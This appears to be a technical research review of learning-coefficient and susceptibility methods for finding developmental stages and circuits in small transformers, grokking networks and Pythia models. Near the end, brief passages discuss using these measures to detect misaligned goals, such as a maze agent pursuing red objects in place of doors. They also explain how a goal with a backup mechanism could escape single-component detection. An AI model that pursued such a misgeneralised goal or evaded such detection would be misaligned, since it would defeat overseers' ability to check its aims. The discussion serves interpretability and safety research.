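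The accounts may be compatible. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introduction to the learning coefficient, includes moves between saddles in deep linear networks among the transitions that the theory predicts, and λ does rise with these moves. We therefore can't use a rise in λ to tell which account is right. However, the free energy formula compares regions that each contain their own lowest point, and a saddle is never the lowest point of a region around it. Applying the formula to a plateau at a saddle therefore requires a further argument.

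In a review of the 2023 proposal, Kosoy identified two missing pieces in the theory. The first is the relation between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation, so an adequate theory might have to replace it with an algorithm that a computer can run. The second is an explanation of what makes neural networks special among the many models with degenerate parameters. Murfet has conceded much of this, and thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, subject to open questions about gradient descent and finite datasets, but offers no deep reason why neural networks in particular do so well on natural data.

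### Sharpness that comes from the measurement

Some abrupt changes may come from the way people score a model and plot the results. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a test gives credit only if all ten are correct. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time, independently of the others, will pass about 3% of the time. At 95% per token, it will pass about 60% of the time. Steady progress on tokens then looks like a sudden new ability. Measures without a pass mark, such as the loss on each token, avoid this problem.

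How abrupt a change looks also depends on the scale of the time axis. The window in which induction heads formed fills a quarter of a linear axis running to 10 billion tokens, but less than a tenth of a logarithmic axis running from a million to 10 billion. Plots of grokking often use a logarithmic axis too, which can make a change that takes up most of the training steps look like a single jump.

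Whether a transition occurs can also depend on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its examples. Chen and colleagues tried 30 seeds in one experiment, and only about a quarter produced a transition. Those runs followed several different routes. Averaging over seeds can hide abrupt changes, because if every run jumps at a different step, the average curve climbs gently. Researchers therefore have to look at individual runs to see whether a change is abrupt, and they need many runs to see whether it is typical.

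### Grokking as a test case

Grokking has the delay and apparent suddenness that a phase transition should have. It happens on a fixed dataset, so n, the number of training examples, can't explain its timing. Most research on grokking still uses small networks. For example, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests the theory in toy settings.

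*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that the term "phase transition" tends to merge: which of two low-loss solutions the posterior prefers, and when gradient descent moves between them. The paper uses the theory only for the first question.

In their main experiment, they trained a two-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53, repeating the training with 100 random seeds. The network grokked. The estimated λ, which they computed from training data alone, rose, then fell as accuracy on unseen examples climbed. They interpret this as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one.

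Here the training loss is already close to zero and λ falls, whereas in the toy model of superposition each fall in loss came with a rise in λ. When two solutions have the same loss and similar constants, the free energy formula makes the one with lower λ more probable by a factor of n^δλ. Even if δλ were only 10, a thousand examples would give odds of 10^30 to one. The general solution could therefore have been more probable under the posterior throughout the long period before the network found it. This may help explain where training ends up, but not why it took so long.

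The paper's theory supports this account less well than its measurements do. Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for λ in both solutions. For the network in their main experiment, which has 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for generalising, whereas the account requires generalising to have the lower λ. The first figure counts only the output weights, with the hidden layer held fixed, so the two aren't really comparable. The second assumes that every hidden unit contributes something distinct, and they note that a trained network may use fewer. It would have to use fewer than about 340 for its λ to fall below the upper limit for memorising. The evidence that λ falls during grokking is therefore the measured curve, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a full theoretical link between the posterior and gradient descent is still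 missing.

They also tracked the Hessian's trace, a standard measure of total curvature. It followed the estimated λ closely until the end of grokking, and both peaked before the network generalised. After grokking ended, λ continued to fall while the curvature rose. An observer could have used either measure to detect the transition.

### What a detector needs from the theory

An alarm for sudden changes needs only a measurement that moves when a network's structure changes and otherwise stays fairly steady, so it doesn't depend on the antecedent hypothesis being true. Researchers can test such a measurement on changes they already understand, such as the formation of induction heads, whatever explains the plateau. They have studied small transformers this way, using the estimated λ to divide training into stages and then checking what the model learned in each.

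Forecasting is much harder, because predicting that a structure will appear in the next thousand steps would require a theory of how gradient descent moves from one region to another. The critical sample size doesn't provide that theory, and neither does extending the formula from losses to rewards by itself, as researchers have done for reinforcement learning.

Theory would also need to support any claim that a curve without abrupt changes means nothing important has happened, and at present it gives a reason to doubt this. If two solutions have the same loss and the same λ, the free energy formula gives no critical sample size at which one overtakes the other. A network could end up with either solution and have the same λ.

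Replying to another question about the Timaeus announcement, one of the toy-model paper's co-authors said that transitions in a language model probably come in many sizes, and that the largest are the easiest to find. There might be a few obvious ones, such as the formation of induction heads, then a wide gap in size, and then only transitions so small that detecting them takes a great deal of computing power or much better methods. If the changes that matter for alignment are all small, the programme could be right about phase transitions and still miss those changes.

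## What have whole-model estimates revealed in small transformers?

In small transformers, the curve of the estimated learning coefficient roughly tracks when a model learns known skills, including induction. The curve also has features that nobody has explained, and it does not show some internal changes that researchers found by other means. None of the studies measured a goal, so the evidence concerns only capabilities and the mechanisms behind them.

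Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed two models through training. The first was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. Induction heads were known to form in models of this design, so the team had tests ready for them.

The second model had about 50,000 parameters and solved regression problems. Each sequence contained up to eight examples, each made of four random numbers and an answer. The answer was a weighted sum of the four numbers plus noise. The weights changed with every sequence and were not included in the input, so the model had to infer them from the earlier examples. Researchers can calculate the best possible prediction for this task and compare the model's predictions with it.

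### From a curve to stages

The team estimated λ at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, and put a stage boundary wherever the curve went flat. The idea comes from the Bayesian account, in which the posterior settles on one solution for a while before shifting to the next.

Peaks and troughs are easy to find, but when a curve only slows in the middle of a climb, someone has to decide how flat it must be to count as a boundary. Judging by the changes in λ in the table below, four of the eight boundaries are peaks or troughs and the other four are slowdowns of this kind. The result also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and whether the slope is taken against training steps or their logarithm. Once these choices are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

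Each boundary marks a pause, so changes happen between boundaries and can take a long time. The procedure does not test whether they are abrupt. The stage in which induction heads formed lasted 8,500 steps, about a sixth of the run.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
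| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position, knows common phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Makes the best guess that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples |
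| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many weights shrink towards zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant |

(LM stands for the language model and LR for the linear regression model.)

The estimates of λ are coarse. The team set nβ, the multiplier in the estimator, from the batch size of 100 rather than the size of the dataset, which makes it about 22 for the language model. An estimate of 22 therefore means that random wandering raised the loss by one nat on average. The curve thus shows how the loss responds to fairly large disturbances, whereas the definition of λ concerns vanishingly small ones. The estimates also took about 200 GPU hours for a model that had trained in about 6, although a version with fewer sampling paths needed less compute and was good enough for repeat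 runs.

### The language model's stages

During the LM1 stage, the model learned bigram statistics, or how often each token follows another. The team compared the model's predictions with the true frequencies and found the closest match around step 900, when the stage ends. By then, the model's score was only 0.3 nats worse than the best possible score.

Two tests distinguish LM2. During this stage, zeroing the weights that encode each token's position in the text began to hurt the model's predictions. The model also got much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens. The team divided out its general improvement at the same positions, so this gain didn't come just from using more context.

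The induction mechanism formed over the next two stages, LM3 and LM4. Throughout both, two heads in the first layer attended increasingly to the preceding token on random sequences. During LM4, two heads in the second layer began attending to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token. The model's gain from context, measured as in Olsson and colleagues' work, grew at the same time. Training used roughly 100,000 tokens per step, so LM4 ran from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than the corresponding change in Olsson and colleagues' models.

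Nobody has explained LM5. It takes up two-thirds of training and lowers the loss by almost as much as LM4, yet λ barely rises and the team found no significant change in structure or behaviour. The estimates are noisy this late in training, and LM5 may be several stages.

The stage names also don't reflect how early the induction circuit began to develop. During LM2, the heads that would later form it were already starting to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal state, before the circuit had any measurable effect on outputs or attention patterns. Someone watching the run live would not have known which heads to check, because the team identified them from the finished model.

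The match between stages and skills is limited evidence because the team found the boundaries first and then looked for measurements that changed around them. With enough measurements, some will change near any boundary, and the paper doesn't report how many changed elsewhere. The bigram result is still hard to dismiss because its best score falls so close to a boundary, and earlier work had led researchers to expect the change in induction. The title of an earlier version said that degeneracy "drives" development. The published title replaces "drives" with "and", and the paper leaves the causal question to future work.

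The match is less clear in a one-layer language model. At step 900, as in the two-layer model, it reached its best bigram score, began to rely on position and started to improve on common phrases. But its λ seems to have fallen between steps 400 and 900, so these changes came at its second boundary, not at its first as in the two-layer model. The team didn't closely investigate why the curves differed. We can't use the shape of the curve to infer what a model has learned, even for two models this similar.

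### Stages where complexity falls

The estimated λ fell during stages LM3, LR3 and LR4, while the loss kept improving. The drop in LM3 was small, but in the regression model the estimate fell by about a third of its earlier increase.

By the end of LR2, the regression model was good at inferring the hidden weights. Over the next two stages, it improved slightly on typical sequences and got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Meanwhile, a large fraction of the weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales the model's internal state before the output, went to zero. When one of these weights is zero, some of the weights after it no longer affect the output and can take any value. Each parameter that becomes completely free in this way lowers λ by 1/2, so a fall of 44 would correspond to about 88 free parameters, which is plausible in a model with 50,000.

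Hoogland and colleagues offer this only as a partial explanation. The argument holds only if the weights are exactly zero, and in practice many are only small. The training also included no penalty on large weights, which would have explicitly pushed them to shrink.

Theory doesn't account for the stages in which loss and λ both fall. In deep linear networks, each new solution is more complex than the last, and in the standard example of a Bayesian transition, loss also falls while λ rises. The free energy formula does favour lower λ at equal loss, but then the posterior shouldn't have settled on the more complex solution earlier. If the estimates are taken at face value, these stages contradict Chen and colleagues' antecedent hypothesis, which rules out a move to both lower loss and lower λ. Terms that the simple formula omits might explain these stages, or the estimates might be misleading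 away from a minimum.

The second possibility, that a steeper slope at the checkpoint lowered the estimate, seems more likely for LM3 than for the regression model. In LM3, the loss was about to fall faster as induction heads formed. In the one-layer model, too, λ dipped just before a bump in the loss. But the loss was nearly flat in LR3 and LR4, so a change in slope poorly explains such a large fall in the estimate.

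### Other seeds and other measures

The stages recurred when the team trained each model with five random seeds. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split further. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. This consistency makes it unlikely that even the small dip in LM3 is noise, but it doesn't rule out a systematic error in the estimator.

The team also compared λ with curvature in the regression model, using the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues. Curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries. It started falling around step 20,000, while λ was still climbing, and started rising again around step 120,000, while λ was falling. In Cullen and colleagues' grokking networks, the two measures had moved together until the end of grokking, so how much λ reveals beyond curvature depends on the model. To be useful, λ also has to reveal more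 than the loss curve, which clearly showed two of the regression model's boundaries but not the language model's.

Researchers can use λ without a prior idea of the mechanism, but Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up as separate stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed view by examining a two-layer language model head by head.

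### A general solution that disappears

Complexity might also explain why a model learns a good general method and then abandons it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using a larger regression transformer with 2.65 million parameters. They drew the hidden weights from a fixed list of tasks and varied its length from 1 to 32,768. They also trained a model with unlimited tasks.

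A model can do well here in two ways. It can memorise the list and work out which entries fit the examples it has seen. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the weights afresh each time and so also works on new tasks. Memorising a finite list always gives lower training loss, but the advantage shrinks as the list gets longer.

Models trained on very few tasks went straight to memorising. Those trained on 362 or more learned something close to ridge regression and kept it. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and their loss on new tasks fell and then rose again. Testing one of these models partway through training would therefore have overestimated how well the final model generalised.

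The proposed explanation is that ridge regression is simpler than memorising a long list of tasks, so models learn it first and later replace it with memorisation, which has a lower loss. To check this, the team estimated λ for the finished models. Models that had memorised short lists had a lower λ than the model trained on unlimited tasks. The estimate grew with the length of the list and exceeded the unlimited-task model's at about the length where the detours began, as it should if the explanation is right.

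Carroll and colleagues never estimated λ while a model was passing through the general solution, and they can't be sure it is the same solution the unlimited-task model reaches. The estimate for memorising models unexpectedly stopped growing beyond 32 tasks. According to the Bayesian account, ridge regression should also always be replaced eventually, but with long lists of tasks it never was. They suggest limited capacity or too little training as possible reasons, but leave the question open.

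Earlier researchers had seen the detour in the loss on new tasks. Carroll and colleagues also found it without using λ or any other measure of complexity. They recorded all the models' predictions on 512 sequences throughout training and calculated the main directions in which those predictions varied. The second direction largely matched the difference between memorising and ridge regression, although the calculation used neither method. The analysis did, however, need a whole family of models to compare.

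### What the curve missed in a sorting model

Researchers can inspect every attention head in a small model that sorts numbers, then check the curve against what they see. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer transformers to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Their main model had two attention heads. At each position, the heads pick out the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copy it to the output.

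The model learned to sort in about a hundred steps, while λ rose quickly. For a while afterwards, its two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later each head took separate ranges, and λ fell as the loss improved a little further. This fall in complexity plausibly happened because the heads stopped duplicating each other's work. It also occurred without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so the penalty can't have caused it.

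Other versions of the model show how loose the connection is. λ also fell slightly in a model with a single head, which had no other head to divide the work with. In a model with three heads, the third head first handled a small range of its own, but around step 5,900 it switched to suppressing the numbers that the other two were copying. The loss on lists of more closely spaced numbers fell with the switch, but neither λ nor the loss on ordinary lists showed it. When the researchers extended the range to about 200 numbers, one head eventually took over the whole range in what looked like a qualitatively different solution, and the loss dropped slightly while λ did not.

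The three-head case matters most for anyone hoping to use λ as a warning sign, because λ didn't change when a component reversed its role. The effect of the reversal appeared on data unlike the training data, while the researchers computed λ on training-like data. These results come from single runs of toy models, and Urdshals and Urdshals tried only three seeds even for the main one. They also chose their stages partly by eye. If they had placed boundaries only at the peaks and troughs of their measures, they would have missed the period in which the heads overlapped.

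### A test with a negative result

An independent study in 2026 directly tested when λ tracks the formation of a circuit. It used the toy model of superposition rather than a transformer, and looked for a jump in the effective rank of the weights, from about 1.81 to 2, as the network starts fully using its two hidden dimensions. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings showed a clean jump. In those runs, λ was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

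The tester then varied how often the inputs were zero. At one setting, the network kept two features and ignored the rest, so there was no superposition and no jump. If movement in λ reflected circuit formation, λ should have moved fairly little there, but it drifted about three times as much as at the standard setting. λ was also late, responding to the jump in rank well after the features emerged at around step 700. The tester concluded that λ can help confirm a change that other measures have found, but is unreliable on its own.

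This is a fair objection to treating any change in λ as a sign of a new circuit. It is less damaging to the stage method, which relies on where the λ curve flattens, not on how much λ changes. A network that keeps two features has also learned something, so λ would be expected to change even without superposition. But an observer who didn't know which setting produced the jump would have picked the wrong one based on the size of the drift in λ.

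## Can estimates restricted to some weights show where a change happens?

An estimate for the whole model may show that a network changed between two checkpoints, but not which part changed. To locate changes, researchers choose the data used to measure the loss and let the sampler vary the weights of only one component, such as an attention head. In small transformers, the resulting curves separate attention heads by function and have helped researchers find a circuit that nobody had described. But the curves show which weights the loss constrains, and those aren't always the ones that changed.

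### Restricting the weights and changing the data

Choose a component C, and split the checkpoint's parameters w* into C's own weights, v*, and all the others, u*. Choose a data distribution q′ as well, which may differ from the training distribution, and let L′ be the loss on it. Now hold u* fixed, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings v near v* for which L′(u*, v) is within ε of L′(u*, v*). Then

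λ(w*; C, q′) = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε → 0.

This is the earlier definition of λ in another form. If q′ is the training distribution, it gives the weight-restricted LLC. If C is the whole network and q′ is another distribution, such as one over computer code, it gives the data-refined LLC. Researchers often combine the two to measure how tightly the chosen data constrain one component's weights while the network's other weights are held fixed.

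The sampler needs little modification. At each step, it computes the usual update on a batch from q′, then discards every part of the update, including noise, that would change a weight outside C. The average loss and the baseline also use data from q′.

Changing the data makes an existing problem worse. The definition assumes that v* is a local minimum of L′, but training lowers the loss on the whole training mix, so even a fully trained network will usually be on a slope when someone measures its loss on code alone. Cai calculated that a slope lowers the estimate. A low value on code could therefore mean that few of a head's weights matter for code, or that the head would do better on code if its weights changed.

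### Heads that work differently develop differently

Wang and colleagues introduced these measures and applied them to the 16 attention heads of the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages LM1 to LM5. To find out, without relying on λ, what each head did, they replaced its output with its average (mean ablation) and searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. An automatic procedure then sorted these predictions by type. The model had two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and eleven "multigram" heads. Multigram heads memorise common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from".

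The heads' curves start out similar and diverge by type during training. In the second layer, four clustering algorithms consistently separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With more clusters, they also grouped together the two multigram heads that specialise in brackets and similar constructions. Clusters matched the head types less closely in the first layer, where one multigram head was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads when only two clusters were used.

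The team chose the number of clusters by eye because the standard quality scores don't work well with only eight curves per layer. Three more training runs provide better evidence. Clusters fitted to the first run sorted most of the new heads correctly, although they misplaced a previous-token head in one run and failed to pick out the current-token head in another. The multigram heads' estimates always began to fall after LM2, even in runs where the whole-model estimate had no LM3 dip, so restricted estimates can show a change that the whole-model estimate does not.

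In the second layer, the heads that follow simple rules ended with low values, while the heads that memorise ended with high ones. Multigram heads that had memorised more distinct sequences tended to end with higher values. This makes sense because one short rule covers induction for any tokens, while a long list of phrases takes many bits to store. We can therefore infer little about a head's importance from a low value. If a goal were a short rule for directing skills the model already had, it might add very little to λ.

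In the finished model, λ ranked the heads in nearly the same order as two other measures. One was the Hessian's trace, and the other was the damage done when Wang and colleagues ablated a head by swapping its output for its output on a different input. The advantage of λ is mostly in its curves over training, which were less noisy than those for the Hessian's trace and made some heads easier to tell apart. Ablation, though, showed more clearly that one first-layer head had behaved unusually for much of training.

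### What code revealed about two induction heads

On code, the estimates were lower for multigram heads and higher for induction heads. Wang and colleagues had predicted the first result because multigram heads had mostly memorised phrases from ordinary prose, and the second because code repeats variable names and syntax.

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical weight-restricted LLCs, but when measured on code, the value for head 1:6 was clearly higher than for head 1:7. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.) This suggested that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition that are common in code. When the team ablated each head and read through the predictions that got worse, those for 1:6 did involve more punctuation and special characters. They judged this from examples, which is weaker support than a count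 would have been.

On code, the curve for head 1:7 also peaked several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. To check this difference in timing, the team ablated each induction head separately, leaving the other to supply the model's gain from context. The gain appeared at about the time the remaining head's curve peaked. When they let both heads' weights vary together, the peak came as the whole model's gain from context levelled off. The two induction heads therefore formed at different times within what looked like one stage in the whole-model curve.

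### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, which can memorise simple multigrams but has no second layer to build on the first. They used its predictions as the target, so the loss measured how much the two-layer model's predictions differed from them. Each head's estimate then reflected how much that head stored about simple multigrams.

Early in training, these estimates resembled the ordinary ones. From around LM3 they fell below the ordinary ones, and the heads with the largest relative fall included the first-layer multigram heads. This was surprising, because ablation showed that those heads helped to predict multigrams throughout training. The team suggested that these heads were losing simple multigrams as they began to support the second layer.

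Three further tests supported this. In the first, the team compared the effects of ablating heads at two checkpoints. At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mostly harmed the completion of words such as "transactions". By the end of training, it mostly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, as did ablating head 1:5 in the second layer. Other functions moved between layers too. Early on, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases like "one year ago". Later, a second-layer head did this, while the first-layer head completed words like "Santiago".

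Second, the team used path patching, which alters what one component passes to another while leaving its other effects alone. They cut only the connection from the first-layer multigram heads to head 1:5. This raised the loss on artificial sentences with nested brackets, and the dependence appeared when expected from the explanation. With unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training. Third, they measured how much each second-layer head reads from the part of the model's internal state that a first-layer head writes to. For pairs of multigram heads, this overlap grew during LM4.

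The path-patching result is the most convincing of the three because the method isolates a single route through the network. The restricted estimates gave the team a surprising list of heads and a rough date for the change, but the team needed the other methods to learn what those heads were doing.

### Susceptibilities

Repeating these estimates for every head on every kind of data takes a lot of sampling. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measured the response to a small shift in the data instead. Mix a little of q′ into the training distribution q, so that it becomes (1 − h)q + hq′. Let φ be the rise in loss when only C's weights vary, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the localized posterior. The susceptibility is

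χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0.

Since nβ⟨φ⟩ is the estimate of C's weight-restricted LLC, χ is roughly the rate at which that LLC changes as the data shifts, up to a constant factor. Nobody has to run the sampler on the shifted data, because the derivative equals a covariance on the original data:

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L).

The shift can be as small as making one token more common after one context. Suppose the random changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make "sat" less likely after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, and Baker and colleagues describe the head as expressing that continuation. If the changes that raise the overall loss tend to make "sat" more likely, χ is positive and the head suppresses it. (They compare each token with the head's average over all tokens.)

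Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same 16 heads on 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including patents, legal opinions and code, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the responses varied. The first direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and it was nearly the same for every head. They connect it with dividing text into words. Some of this uniformity may come from the estimator, which contains a term that is identical for every head apart from a scale factor.

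The second direction accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it picked out the induction circuit. It separated the previous-token, current-token and induction heads from all the other heads. Among the tokens, it separated repeated sequences from word endings. The same split appeared in all four training runs, even though different heads made up the circuit in each. This is a strong result because the calculation used no labels for heads or tokens, although recognising the split as the induction circuit did require labels from earlier research.

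A susceptibility near zero is hard to interpret because large positive and negative effects can cancel. For one head and a dataset of ordinary web pages, the positive responses to individual tokens added up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000, so the head's overall response was tiny. Susceptibilities for individual tokens were also almost uncorrelated with the damage from ablating the head. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that the two methods provide different information, but it also means that ablation can't confirm the susceptibility for an individual token.

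Each component needs its own run of the sampler, so the cost rises with the number of components. Baker and colleagues estimate that covering all 384 heads of a 1.4-billion-parameter model costs about $5,000 for one checkpoint.

### Watching the responses develop

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed these responses through training. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so it is a point in 16 dimensions. The paper flattened these points into a picture at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 using UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together.

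At step 9,000, the picture shows a long, thin body with the types of token mixed together across its width. By step 17,500, after the induction circuit has formed, the body is thicker and repeated sequences lie along one side. Consistent with the picture, the share of the repeated sequences' variation that lies along the induction direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between those two checkpoints. The average response to repeated sequences began rising slowly around step 2,000, long before it rose rapidly, so this measure also suggests that the circuit developed gradually at first.

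The UMAP plot also showed an unexpected structure, which the team named the "spacing fin". It consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many came before, which suggests that the model had learned to count them. No small group of heads obviously accounts for the fin, and Wang, Baker and colleagues cannot fully explain how the counting works. The fin may be prominent partly because the tokenizer produces many separate spaces. UMAP can also distort distances, although the team focused on large features that the distortion was unlikely to have created.

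Of the findings in these studies, the discovery of the spacing fin comes closest to a search for an unknown disposition. The researchers noticed a structure they hadn't been looking for and could identify which inputs it involved, but not which weights produced it or how.

### Why a rise may not mark the spot

These estimates require researchers to choose components of the model. Attention heads are a natural choice in a model made mostly of them, but the important unit might be part of a head or a group of several. Checking every group soon becomes impractical, since 16 heads form 65,535 possible groups, and 384 heads form 73,536 pairs alone. The interpretability company Goodfire has tried to avoid this manual choice by learning how to divide the weights into simple parts whose interactions researchers can then study.

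A function that several components share may not show up in the estimate for any one of them. Suppose two components have errors u and v, and the model does well if either is correct, so that the loss is u²v². When both are correct, either one can change without raising the loss as long as the other stays fixed, so each has a weight-restricted LLC of 0, although the LLC for the two together is 1/2. A search through single components could therefore miss a misaligned goal that has a backup mechanism.

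Estimates restricted to some weights don't always add up to the whole-model estimate. If the loss is (u + v)², λ is 1/2 for u alone, for v alone, and for the pair. An observer therefore can't divide a rise in the whole-model estimate among the heads and attribute it to the head with the largest share.

A head's curve can rise even when the head hasn't changed. Suppose a later layer multiplies an error x in the head's output by b, making the loss ½b²x². The exact λ is 1/2 for any nonzero b. But with the settings Wang and colleagues used (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), a perfect sampler would return about 0.07 when b is 1 and 0.39 when b is 5. The estimate rises because the later layer makes the loss more sensitive to the head's weights. To show that the head itself had changed, a researcher would have to compare its weights across checkpoints or transplant the later version of the head into the earlier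 model.

Correctly locating a change in a component doesn't show what that component computes, though susceptibilities give some clues. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a small public language model. They found 510 interpretable clusters, including exponents in mathematical expressions and full stops inside abbreviations. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking down a network's internal activity, had found in a related model. The clusters show which patterns in text the model responds to, but not the steps by which it responds.

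Some evidence suggests that susceptibilities can also distinguish between algorithms. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) computed them for 38,019 small automata, simple machines that read a string and accept or reject it. All the machines gave the same answers on a set of test strings, but those that sent accepted and rejected strings through entirely separate internal states formed a distinct group. This is encouraging for research on goals, because different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. However, the researchers could inspect every machine's complete design to see what the group had in common, and nobody has such a description of a language model.

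### From an induction head to a goal

Researchers looking for induction heads already had a test for them and knew the mechanism. Anyone looking for goals in the same way would need a comparable test and a known mechanism for each goal they suspected.

Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent might be seeking either doors or red objects. If the estimate for one layer jumped during training, the agent might have learned to find its way, to recognise doors or to pursue red objects. In new mazes where the doors are not red but other objects are, an agent that pursues red objects will do badly if the loss still rewards reaching doors. Its weights will then be far from a minimum, and the estimate will be hard to trust. Using the checkpoint's own choices as the target could avoid this, much as Wang and colleagues used a one-layer model's predictions. The checkpoint would then match the target perfectly,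 and the estimate would indicate which weights its current choices depend on.

The next step would be to vary only what separates the candidate goals. For agents, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proposes susceptibilities that measure the response to a change in the reward or the starting situations. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*. In the maze, a researcher could change the colour of the doors and see which components respond.

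A component that responds to colour might play no part in setting the goal, because an agent has to see red whether it seeks red or avoids it. If altering the component redirected the agent, the researcher could repeat the alteration at earlier checkpoints to find out when the component began to determine the agent's target. The target might also depend on slight changes in many components, as the model's counting of spaces may, and then there would be no single component to alter.

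## Do the measurements hold up in larger language models?

The measurements hold up only partly in larger models. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, estimates of the learning coefficient rise fairly steadily during training and agree with a separate measure of complexity. But researchers have not used them to divide such a model's training into stages. The closest check used a model with a billion parameters, and the standard sampler disturbed the weights so much that its results could not be read as estimates of the learning coefficient.

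### The models and the measurements

Most work on models with more than a few million parameters uses Pythia, a family of public language models of different sizes. The models were all trained on the same text in the same order, and their developers released checkpoints from throughout training. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues estimated λ for whole Pythia models. Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small change in the data. Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun examined every component of one Pythia model in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

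| Parameters | Study | What it measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | Hoogland and colleagues | λ of the whole model | Throughout training |
| 3 million | Wang, Hoogland and colleagues | λ of single attention heads | Throughout training |
| 3 million | Wang, Baker and colleagues | Susceptibilities | Throughout training |
| 14 million | Gordon and colleagues | Susceptibilities, sorted into clusters | Finished model |
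| 31 million to 1.4 billion | Gordon and colleagues | Whether the same clusters persist | Finished models |
| 14 million to 6.9 billion | Urdshals and colleagues | λ of the whole model | Steps 2,000 to 90,000 |
| 1 billion | Ji, Wang and Sun | Sensitivity of 144 components | All 154 checkpoints |

Researchers have also applied these methods to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Of the studies in the table, only those on 3-million-parameter models connect the curves to stages of learning.

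### Complexity and compressibility

If many of a network's parameters can vary freely, the network should still work when they are stored less precisely. Urdshals and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about codes. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network design, and the sender must transmit n pieces of data. The sender first describes a setting of the network's parameters, then uses the network's predictions to shorten the message. They proved that some code of this kind produces messages only about λ log n longer than the best possible code does.

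A less formal argument extends this to quantization, which means rounding every weight to one of a limited set of values. To keep the rise in loss below ε in a network with d parameters, each parameter needs roughly

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits. A checkpoint with a higher λ should therefore need finer rounding.

To test this, the team rounded each checkpoint's weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats, which makes the correct token about 40% less likely on average. Checkpoints with higher estimates of λ needed more rounding levels. The team fitted a straight line only to selected ranges of checkpoints, where it accounted for at least 98% of the variation.

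Other kinds of compression gave less clear results. When the team discarded the weakest directions in the weight matrices, the relationship mostly held, but it flattened late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected result, while adding equal noise to all weights gave a more complicated one. Removing attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare with λ.

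The agreement is real, but it is a weak test of whether λ can detect developmental changes. λ and the number of rounding levels both rise during training, and the paper's plots look much the same when the training step replaces λ. Almost any steadily rising quantity would have correlated well. A harder test would be to check whether compressibility also jumped or fell when λ did, but λ rose smoothly in the models with 160 million parameters or more.

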